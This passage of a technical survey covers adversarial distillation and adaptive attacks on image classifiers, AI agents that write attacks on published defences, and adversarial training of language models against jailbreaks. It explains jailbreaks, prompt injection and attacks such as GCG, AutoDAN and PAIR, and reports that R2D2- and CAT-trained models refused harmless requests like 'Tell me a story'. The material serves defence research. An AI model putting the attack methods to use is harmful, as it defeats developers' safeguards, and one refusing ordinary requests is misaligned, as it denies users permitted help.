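The condition holds when the student's perturbation brings the teacher's output at least as close to its output under the teacher's own worst perturbation as to its output on the original image. The teacher may still classify the perturbed image correctly. The last column of the table gives the share of training images that meet this condition. Across the fifteen teachers, a higher share was associated with a more robust student.

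Lee and Chung attribute this to the teacher's confidence. A very robust teacher hardly reacts to the student's perturbations and gives the correct class a probability of nearly 100%, so its soft labels are almost hard labels and no longer protect the student against overfitting. Lee and Chung trained students on separate halves of the data and compared their predictions under attack. The predictions varied about 14 times as much with the 73.71% teacher as with the 56.94% one. The stronger teacher's student also lost 5.44 points of accuracy under PGD between its best epoch and its last, compared with 0.15 for the other student. When they mixed the correct hard label into a good teacher's output, the variation rose steadily with the hard label's share. This is the best evidence that confidence is a cause, because nothing else about the teacher changed.

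The evidence that transferable attacks are themselves a cause is weaker. RSLAD takes its labels from the teacher's output on the clean image, so training never uses the teacher's outputs on attacked images. In these experiments, a low share of transferable attacks is probably more a sign of an overconfident teacher than a separate problem.

#### Reweighting the training images

Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, gives more weight to images on which the student's attack makes the teacher less certain. Finding the teacher's own worst perturbation for every image would be expensive, so they use the entropy of the teacher's output p on the student's attacked image:

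H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

If the teacher gives 99% to one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly, its prediction has an entropy of 0.08. If it gives only 60% to one class, the entropy is 1.55, so that image gets about 20 times as much weight. Lee and Chung derive a lower bound that connects entropy to transferability, but they concede that the bound can be useless for overconfident teachers and call the weighting a heuristic.

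SAAD builds on AdaAD and IGDM. With the 73.71% teacher, the ResNet-18 student reached 50.34% under AutoAttack with SAAD, compared with 44.94% with IGDM, averaged over three runs. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.27% compared with 84.75%. MobileNetV2 gained 6.3 points. The gains were smaller on harder datasets, from 24.81% to 27.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.52% to 23.42% on Tiny ImageNet. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains on the teacher's labels for the clean versions of the low-weight images. It reached 85.54% clean accuracy and 50.14% under AutoAttack, which is 1.27 points higher than SAAD on clean images and only 0.20 points lower under attack.

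Choosing a different teacher helped even more. IGDM without reweighting reached 53.45% with the 56.94% teacher. With another uncertain teacher, SAAD scored 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%, so reweighting adds little when the teacher is suitable. SAAD is mainly useful to a defender who has only confident teachers, or who cannot tell in advance which kind a teacher is.

### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

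In a second paper, published in May 2026, Lee and Chung called low transferability a symptom and proposed that the underlying cause is a set of CIFAR-10 training images, the same ones they use to explain robust overfitting. They call these images robustly unlearnable for a given network design, because all 60 networks of that design got them wrong under attack, even at the epoch when each network was most robust. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, or 18% of the 50,000 training images, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, or 3%. Larger networks can learn many of them, so the images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted.

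A large teacher may be highly confident about an image that is unlearnable for its student. To see what follows, Lee and Chung analysed a simplified model with two classes. Each input consists of several patches, one with a signal and the rest with random noise. In most inputs the signal is a feature that the student can detect, and in a few it is a feature that the student cannot detect at all. They compare two teachers, both of them robust:

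- **The confident teacher** detects both features and assigns the correct class nearly 100% on every input.
- **The uncertain teacher** is confident about the learnable inputs but gives the unlearnable ones 50% for each class.

On an unlearnable input, the student starts by giving the correct class a probability of about 50%. The uncertain teacher's label is also 50%, so the gradient of the ARD loss is zero and the input does not change the student. With the confident teacher, the gradient for the correct class stays at about −0.5, and the student can reduce its loss only by memorising the noise in that input. An attacker can later add the same noise to other inputs and outweigh the real signal.

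Lee and Chung proved that both students learn the learnable feature. The student's robust error on new learnable inputs then goes to zero with the uncertain teacher, but stays at about one half or more with the confident one. Adversarial training on hard labels fails in the same way, because hard labels are maximally confident.

#### How far the theory reaches

The proof needs strong assumptions:

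- The student has two layers and an unusual activation function, which cubes its input.
- The student is completely blind to one of the two features, which are also fully independent of each other.
- During training, attacks can change only the patch that holds the signal.
- The input dimension must grow at least as fast as roughly the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images that would be 2.5 billion, ignoring constants, and its images have 3,072 values.
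- Only a handful of inputs may be unlearnable, at most about the logarithm of the dimension. For a real ResNet-18 there are more than 5,000.
- The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers a long but limited training time.

The theorem is therefore best read as showing that the mechanism is possible. The evidence that it operates in real networks comes from experiments. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable. As that share rose, robust accuracy on test images fell for students of a confident teacher and for models trained with PGD, but held steady for students of an uncertain teacher.

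They also tested the theory's practical implication, that a teacher should have high entropy on the unlearnable images. A single PGD-trained network is enough to find an approximate set of these images. Across a wide range of public teachers, higher entropy on them correlated with a more robust student, while higher robust accuracy in the teacher correlated with a less robust one. Averaged over five distillation methods, ResNet-18 students reached 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with a teacher whose entropy was 0.059, and 50.59% with one whose entropy was 1.882.

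Early stopping would close part of this gap, but it can't fully make up for a bad choice of teacher. By the end of training, the students of the low-entropy teacher had lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy from their peak, compared with 0.53 for the others. Roughly half of the final difference under PGD arose during this late decline, and the other half was already present at the peak.

This account changes the capacity-gap explanation more than it refutes it. The student's capacity still matters because it determines which images are unlearnable, but the teacher's confidence on those images matters rather than its size, so a large teacher can still work well. The account fits the ResNet-18 teacher less well. This teacher has the same design as its student, so it should be unable to learn roughly the same images, yet the student trained with RSLAD did worse than one trained with TRADES and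 no teacher. One possible reason is memorisation. When Lee and Chung distilled a network into a copy of itself, a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, but one saved at the end of training increased it.

The best teacher in the December table also supports the emphasis on confidence. It was trained with LTD, which Lee and colleagues describe as replacing hard labels with soft ones during adversarial training. This may be why the teacher remains uncertain on difficult images.

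### Adding a teacher for clean accuracy

*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that putting more weight on the original hard labels improves a student's clean accuracy, while putting more weight on the teacher's labels makes it more robust. For RSLAD, the best compromise was close to an even mix of the two.

A student can also learn from two teachers. *Mitigating the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) describes MTARD, in which an ordinary teacher labels the clean images and a robust teacher labels the attacked ones. In the MobileNetV2 comparison above, ARD gave higher clean accuracy with an ordinary teacher and higher robust accuracy with a robust one. Using both teachers would ideally combine these strengths, but they may give the student conflicting guidance, since the most accurate clean predictions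 often rely on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

### Distillation for certified robustness

All the robust accuracies so far were measured using an attack, so a better attack could lower them. Certified training instead aims for networks whose answers a program can prove correct for every perturbation within the budget. Exact proofs are slow, as Tjeng and colleagues showed, so training needs a faster approximation.

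The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range at each layer. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and the attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.1. Then a lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so the output lies between 0.1 and 0.7. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class at the last layer exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so IBP overestimates how much an attacker can change the output, and networks trained on it alone lose a lot of accuracy on clean inputs.

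PGD gives a loss that is at most the true worst case, and IBP gives one that is at least as high. Recent certified training combines the two. Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with adversarial distillation in a method called AD-CERT, whose main loss is

(1 − α) · D( t(x), s(x + δ) ) + α · L_IBP

The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design as the student, so distillation is not meant to make the model smaller here. The teacher affects only the first term and is not used to calculate the ranges, so a bad teacher can make the student worse but cannot make a certificate false. Compared with IBP and PGD training, the only extra computation is training the teacher and running it once on each batch.

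Under the same training set-up, AD-CERT certified up to 5.40 percentage points more of the test images than a method that distils internal features, though the typical gain was smaller. Melis and colleagues also found that distilling outputs on attacked images preserved more of the teacher's robustness than distilling features or using clean images, which agrees with the results for ordinary adversarial distillation. The certificates cover only L∞ changes within the stated budget, and the benchmarks used only ReLU networks.

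### What adversarial distillation assumes

Adversarial distillation, like adversarial training, assumes that the attacker's perturbations stay within the set used in training, and the teacher does not remove this limit. One of Lee and Chung's SAAD students scored 50.35% under AutoAttack but averaged only 27.19% against six kinds of attack it had not trained on, including larger perturbation budgets and changes not defined by a norm. ARD averaged 18.25% against the same six.

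An attacker who knows everything about the student seems to gain little from access to a robust teacher-sized network, judging by the transfer tests of Li, Liu and their co-authors. Perturbations generated on a robust WideResNet left the CGARD student with 66.94% accuracy, while PGD run directly on the student left it with 56.47%.

The assumptions about the teacher are more demanding. It must have the same classes as the student, resist the same kind of perturbation, and give low-confidence predictions on the images the student cannot learn. ARD and RSLAD need only its probabilities for clean images, which the defender can obtain without seeing its parameters. AdaAD also needs its gradients at every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation with a large teacher. Lee and Chung reduce this to one gradient computation per image by treating the teacher as linear within the perturbation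 budget.

The student still needs adversarial training, so its smaller size saves memory and computation only after deployment. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student has about 5% as many parameters as its WideResNet-34-10 teacher and needs about 1.4% as much arithmetic to classify an image.

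## Adaptive attacks: why surviving known attacks proves little

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation was adaptive because they knew that the defence inflates the logits, so they scaled them back down. Standard FGSM and PGD are not adaptive, since they run the same way against every network.

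People also call an attack adaptive when it adjusts as it runs, for example by learning from the model's answers. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, therefore uses "defense-adaptive" for attacks designed around a defence and "iterative-adaptive" for those that improve from query to query. An iterative-adaptive attack can still miss a weakness that would be obvious to anyone who had read the defence's code.

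### The argument for adaptive attacks

The argument has three premises:

- **The defence comes first.** The defender trains and releases a network, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like.
- **The attacker chooses the method.** The threat model limits what the attacker knows and how far they may change the image, but not which loss they maximise or how they search.
- **Robustness is a claim about every allowed perturbation.** A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example. A failed attack shows only that one search did not find any.

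Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and it may be far too high if the attack does not suit the defence. Surviving attacks that are older than the defence is especially weak evidence, because the defender could keep changing the design during development until those attacks failed, whether or not the network became more robust.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem that, for any attack, somebody can build a non-robust defence that stops it. For example, multiplying a trained network's logits by a huge constant stops PGD on the cross-entropy loss. They recommend using known attacks, including adaptive attacks that broke earlier defences, only as a sanity check.

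### Do real attackers know this much?

Tests against a fully informed attacker can be too pessimistic, because real attackers rarely see a network's parameters and may not know which defence it uses. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was much more accurate under black-box attacks than under white-box ones.

However, transfer attacks and query attacks need neither the parameters nor a description of the defence. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target model many slightly different images and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct class. The parameters may also leak.

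A useless defence can also look good when it is tested against an attacker who doesn't account for it. Mixup inference, which Tramèr and colleagues studied, blends each image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's outputs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.4% when the attacker ignored the blending and about 57% under the inventors' own adaptive attack, which averaged several finished perturbations that were each ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient computation, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without the defence scored 42.5%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from weak attacks.

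### Average accuracy and the worst attack for each image

Testers often run several attacks and report a separate accuracy for each. An attacker can succeed more often by trying all of them on every image and keeping whichever works.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 50, and attack B fools it on images 41 to 80.

| Measure | Robust accuracy |
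|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 50% |
| Attack B alone | 60% |
| Average of the two | 55% |
| Worst attack for each image | 20% |

Only images 81 to 100 survive both attacks, so 20% is the right figure for an attacker who may use either. With n images, write sᵢₐ = 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 if it does not. The accuracy is then

(1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ sᵢₐ

This number also depends on how many images both attacks succeed on, so the separate scores do not determine it. Here there are ten such images. Accuracy would be 10% if there were none, and 50% if A succeeded on every image that B did.

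Testing a defence against many similar attacks therefore adds little evidence that it is robust. One defence in the 2020 study trained several networks to differ in their predictions. Its inventors tested it with many attacks, but three of these were close variants of PGD with only ten steps each. They reported 48% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size cut this to 26%, taking 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times per image cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then added a very different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. A few repeats of this attack cut accuracy to 0%.

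Repeats matter even more when a defence is random. Another defence in the study misclassified unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time by chance. If a model gets an image wrong one time in ten, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one wrong answer. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how many attempts the threat model allows.

Average and worst-case robustness also differ across norms. Talluri measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points between them for leading CIFAR-10 models.

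### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that defences need adaptive tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they selected thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas. Nearly all thirteen had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

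Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. In most cases, accuracy fell to about that of an undefended network. They contacted the inventors of every defence, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. The table shows six of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the earlier attack |
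|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | Too few steps, too small |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients |
| Fixed target point for each class | 24% | Under 0.5% | Cross-entropy did not suit the logits |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| Random pixel removal with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
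| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% | Maximised the wrong quantity |

The new attacks used only well-known tools, such as PGD, averaged gradients and smooth approximations, and were simpler than the attacks they replaced. The original evaluation of one defence had combined four loss terms in a single attack, which made it hard to optimise. Its version of PGD also left out the sign function, so its steps were tiny wherever the network was confident.

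#### Logits like those of a distilled network

The defence with fixed target points replaces the usual training loss. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and training moves that point towards a fixed target for the image's class. The network then predicts the class whose target is nearest.

The inventors attacked the defence in the standard way, using the negative distances to the targets as logits, applying a softmax and running PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, which also produces very large gaps between logits.

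They first tried the attack that had broken distillation, which divides the logits by a large constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, which shows that an adaptive attack on one defence may not work on related defences. They then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to the target of a wrong class, trying each wrong class in turn. This distance has to become small for the network to output that class, and its gradient doesn't vanish when the target is far away. This second attack reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

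#### Adversarially trained detectors

Another defence extends adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. It trains one detector per class, which should accept ordinary images of its own class and reject images of other classes, even when an attack has altered them. In one version, a standard classifier names a class and the detector for that class decides whether to accept the image. Tramèr and colleagues thought the inventors had done everything right, and at first expected their own attacks to fail.

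They found a flaw in the objective of the inventors' attack. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog but the truck detector has the highest of these scores, the attack keeps raising the truck score, although only the dog detector can accept the image. This wastes much of the perturbation budget.

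For each wrong class, the new attack alters the image to make the classifier predict that class, then raises the score from that class's detector. It keeps the best result across all the wrong classes. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

A second version has no separate classifier, so the detector with the highest score determines the answer. The original attack could improve its objective by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. The corrected attack lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, below the accuracy that PGD adversarial training achieves alone.

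Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the detectors seem to have some real robustness, though much less than reported. The study is stronger evidence that the original tests were unreliable than that all thirteen ideas are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction.

#### When a weak attack is also the training attack

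An attack poorly suited to a defence does more harm when the defender uses it for training as well as evaluation. The pixel-removal defence deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 50% accuracy under attack. An attack that averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 32%. A network of the same design scores over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the training attack, which ignored the randomness, was too weak to find the worst perturbations. Thermometer encoding had failed in much the same way.

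### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their quality varies from one paper to the next. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a shared minimum that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- **Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size.
- **Auto-PGD on a targeted loss.** It uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
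- **FAB.** This white-box attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and also tries nine target classes.
- **Square.** This black-box attack makes random changes and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

A fixed step size can weaken PGD, so Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget, and checks its progress at set points. The first check comes after 22 of the 100 steps, and the intervals then get shorter. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After each cut, it restarts from the best point so far. The smaller steps make the search finer after wide exploration early on.

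The scale-free loss is called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 1 and −2, with the first class correct, it is −4/7, or −0.57. For a network with logits of 500, 100 and −200 it is −400/700, which is the same, so the inflated logits of a distilled network make no difference. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class takes the lead. If the logits change to 2.9, 3.1 and −2, it is 0.2/5.1, or about 0.04. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this formula.

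The choice of loss seems to matter more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best general setting of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded 10 points. Some of the researchers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. A fixed, well-designed test is thus better than letting every defender choose and tune their own.

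#### Why AutoAttack is not adaptive

AutoAttack's Auto-PGD component adjusts its step size according to its progress, but AutoAttack does not adapt to how a defence works. It makes no adjustment when only one of ten detectors matters, or when an earlier processing step makes the gradients useless. It also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images. Defenders know in advance exactly which attacks it contains, so they can build or select networks that do well on it.

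Croce and Hein accept that AutoAttack is a minimum test and not a final one. Their evaluation included four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two of these four, against which AutoAttack had only partly succeeded. Talluri cites a later attack that lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

How much this matters depends on the defence. Ordinary adversarial training adds no detector, random step or preprocessing that an attacker could target, and AutoAttack's Auto-PGD attacks maximise losses that suit a normal classifier. A good AutoAttack score is therefore fairly good evidence that an adversarially trained network is robust, but much weaker evidence for a defence with an unusual design.

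### A 2026 test case: 76.63% without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. If that figure is accurate, it beats the 75.28% of MeanSparse, which builds on an adversarially trained network. The new network is trained without adversarial examples, so training takes far less computation.

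Each of its internal units is an oscillator, a pair of numbers that marks a direction on a circle. The oscillators start in random directions, and over several rounds each one turns in response to the image and its neighbours. This may keep a small disturbance from spreading. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict its own representation of one altered version of an image from another version of the same image. Without this first stage, the oscillator network scored 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored close to zero with or without this stage.

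Habibi and colleagues tested the network in several ways:

| Test at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The AutoAttack version for random defences adapts to the randomness by averaging each gradient, here over 20 random starts of the oscillators. Accuracy under PGD also falls as the number of steps rises, as expected when gradients are useful.

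The most revealing result is that examples made on a different network fooled this one more often than attacks with full access to its parameters did, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. Transfer from an ordinarily trained network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only about one point, compared with 16 points here. Habibi and colleagues point out that Square, a query attack, did worse than the white-box attacks, which is the expected order. This is weak reassurance, because query attacks tend to do badly against randomised defences, as Tramèr and colleagues noted in another case.

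The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.59%, below that of the best adversarially trained networks. An attacker who can use either method on each image could lower it further. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 10.2 percentage points from its clean level, and the transferred examples lowered it by 16.2. If the two attacks fooled the network on entirely different images, accuracy would be about 60.4%.

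None of these tests was designed specifically to attack the oscillators. An adaptive attacker might try to control their final directions, use a similar oscillator network to generate transferred examples, or fix the random starts to see whether randomness is hiding weaknesses. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure. They also found that giving each oscillator four numbers instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%, and they can only conjecture why. The idea is interesting, but its robustness will remain unknown until someone tests it with an attack designed for it.

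The comparison with earlier random defences is also inconclusive. The strongest competitor in the paper, at 71.29%, uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, and defences of this type have already failed against attacks that computed gradients correctly.

### Can AI agents design adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that "no automated tool", however sophisticated, could fully evaluate a defence. They were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An AI agent (a language model that can read files and write and run code) can instead study each defence and write a new attack for it.

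Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study. They searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and found 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 cleaner implementations written as course exercises. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. Giving it the paper as well did not help. The attack succeeds if accuracy on the altered images falls below half of the accuracy on the clean ones.

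General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows the number of the 51 real defences for which this agent, using the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each stage.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly | 31 |
| Make it produce gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
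| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

This gave a success rate of 21% on real defences and 54% on the exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Messy code caused much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

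These early agents were also poor at adapting attacks to specific defences. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, they never found the right fix. In one case, the agent replaced the missing gradient with that of a function that summed the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. Most of the successes therefore came from getting a standard attack to run on unfamiliar code.

Scores rose quickly. In the paper's conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of several agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published scores therefore date from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

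A perfect attacker might score below 100%, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, for example, kept slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so that attack would count as a failure under the benchmark's rule.

Newer work on attacking language models provides evidence that adaptive attacks do not always need a human designer. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 existing attack methods developed new algorithms that outperformed those methods. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded against four of five defences that had resisted fixed attacks. Neither paper tested image classifiers.

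The 2020 argument against fixed tests still holds, since a defender can always prepare for a known list of attacks. But the claim that automation cannot replace hand-designed attacks now looks too strong. In the March 2025 experiments, an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so defenders could afford to run one before publishing. If the agent fails, they should check how far it got. On 20 of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got the network running correctly, so its failure to break them was not evidence of robustness.

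## Both methods in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Attackers target these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping a model working for another person will follow them. Researchers have tried adversarial training and distillation as defences against both.

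### What changes when the input is text

In image attacks, the budget is small so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. A jailbreaker has no such limit and can rewrite the whole request, wrap it in a story or add a string of nonsense. The attack works as long as the model gives the harmful answer. No norm describes the set of possible changes, so the defender cannot specify in advance everything the attacker may do.

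Searching for adversarial text is hard even when the attacker may only add 20 tokens to the end of a request, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible endings. With an image, the gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken slightly, but tokens cannot be changed slightly, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and check the result. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack of this kind, uses gradients only to suggest promising swaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token ending. PGD on an image typically takes between 7 and 100 steps.

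Researchers also measure success differently for language models, using the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. A model can also reach a rate of zero by refusing everything, much as an image classifier can resist every attack by always giving the same answer. The rate is therefore of little use without the share of harmless requests that the model still answers.

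### Training on attacks found by search

The direct approach is to run a text attack during training, as Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 does with GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make a language model more robust to a range of attacks.

R2D2 saves time by running only five steps of GCG for each training update. Each adversarial example still takes a total of 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model. One update took 26 minutes on a high-end processor.

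### Perturbing embeddings instead

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A defender can attack the model by changing these numbers slightly, much as PGD changes pixels. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, but that doesn't matter during training.

Xhonneux and colleagues built a method called CAT on this idea. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attack takes ten gradient steps to find a shift δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The shift to each token's embedding must stay within an L2 budget, which for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, was 5% of the average size of an embedding. Writing f(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y, training then minimises

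−E[ log f(y | x + δ) − log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] − Eᵤ[ log f(yᵤ | xᵤ) ]

E is the average over the harmful requests, and Eᵤ is the average over ordinary conversations.

- **The first term** makes the refusal more likely under attack.
- **The second term** makes the harmful answer less likely under attack.
- **The third term** keeps the model useful by training it on helpful answers yᵤ to ordinary requests xᵤ. Training used seven of these for every harmful request.

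This differs slightly from the min-max objective used for images, because the attacker only raises the probability of ŷ, while the defender's objective also includes the refusal and ordinary conversations.

The second term can easily dominate the loss. Halving the harmful answer's probability lowers the loss by 0.69 whether the probability falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.002% to 0.001%, so the loss can keep falling long after the probability has become negligible. In early experiments, models trained until this term was very low generally stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a threshold beyond which reducing the term further barely lowers the loss.

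CAT needs 20 passes per adversarial example, and R2D2 needs about 129 times as many. Over all of training, CAT used 234,000 passes and R2D2 used 165.6 million, a ratio of about 700. Part of that larger gap comes from CAT's shorter training and smaller batches, so the number of passes per example is the fairer comparison.

The table shows the success rates of three attacks before and after training. GCG searches over tokens, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts through small random changes, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The section on distillation explains CAPO, a variant of CAT.

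| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
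| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

CAT clearly helped against GCG, but PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral-7B and as often as before on Phi-3-Mini. R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack it trained on, but did much worse against PAIR. The paper's text gives its PAIR result as 40% instead of 60%. Each attack figure comes from only 40 requests, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

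The R2D2 model also refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story", though it answered that request when the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing. CAT had the same problem. On 5,700 exam questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 and a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. The usual way of running that exam hides these refusals because it leaves out the chat format that users' questions normally come in.

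#### Why this should work against real text

Adversarial training protects an image classifier mainly against the kinds of perturbation used in training. CAT trains a language model on perturbations within a small region around each token's embedding. A real jailbreak adds or replaces whole tokens, so it lies outside that region, and any protection CAT gives against it has to come from generalisation.

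There is some evidence that training against embedding attacks also protects against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on Gemma without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the perturbations matter. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value they report implies that this comes from only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a robustness bound for a much simpler model, a linear transformer. The bound is good when the model's embedding matrix stretches its input neither too much nor too little in any direction. This is a possible explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that a real chatbot will be robust.

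#### Later versions

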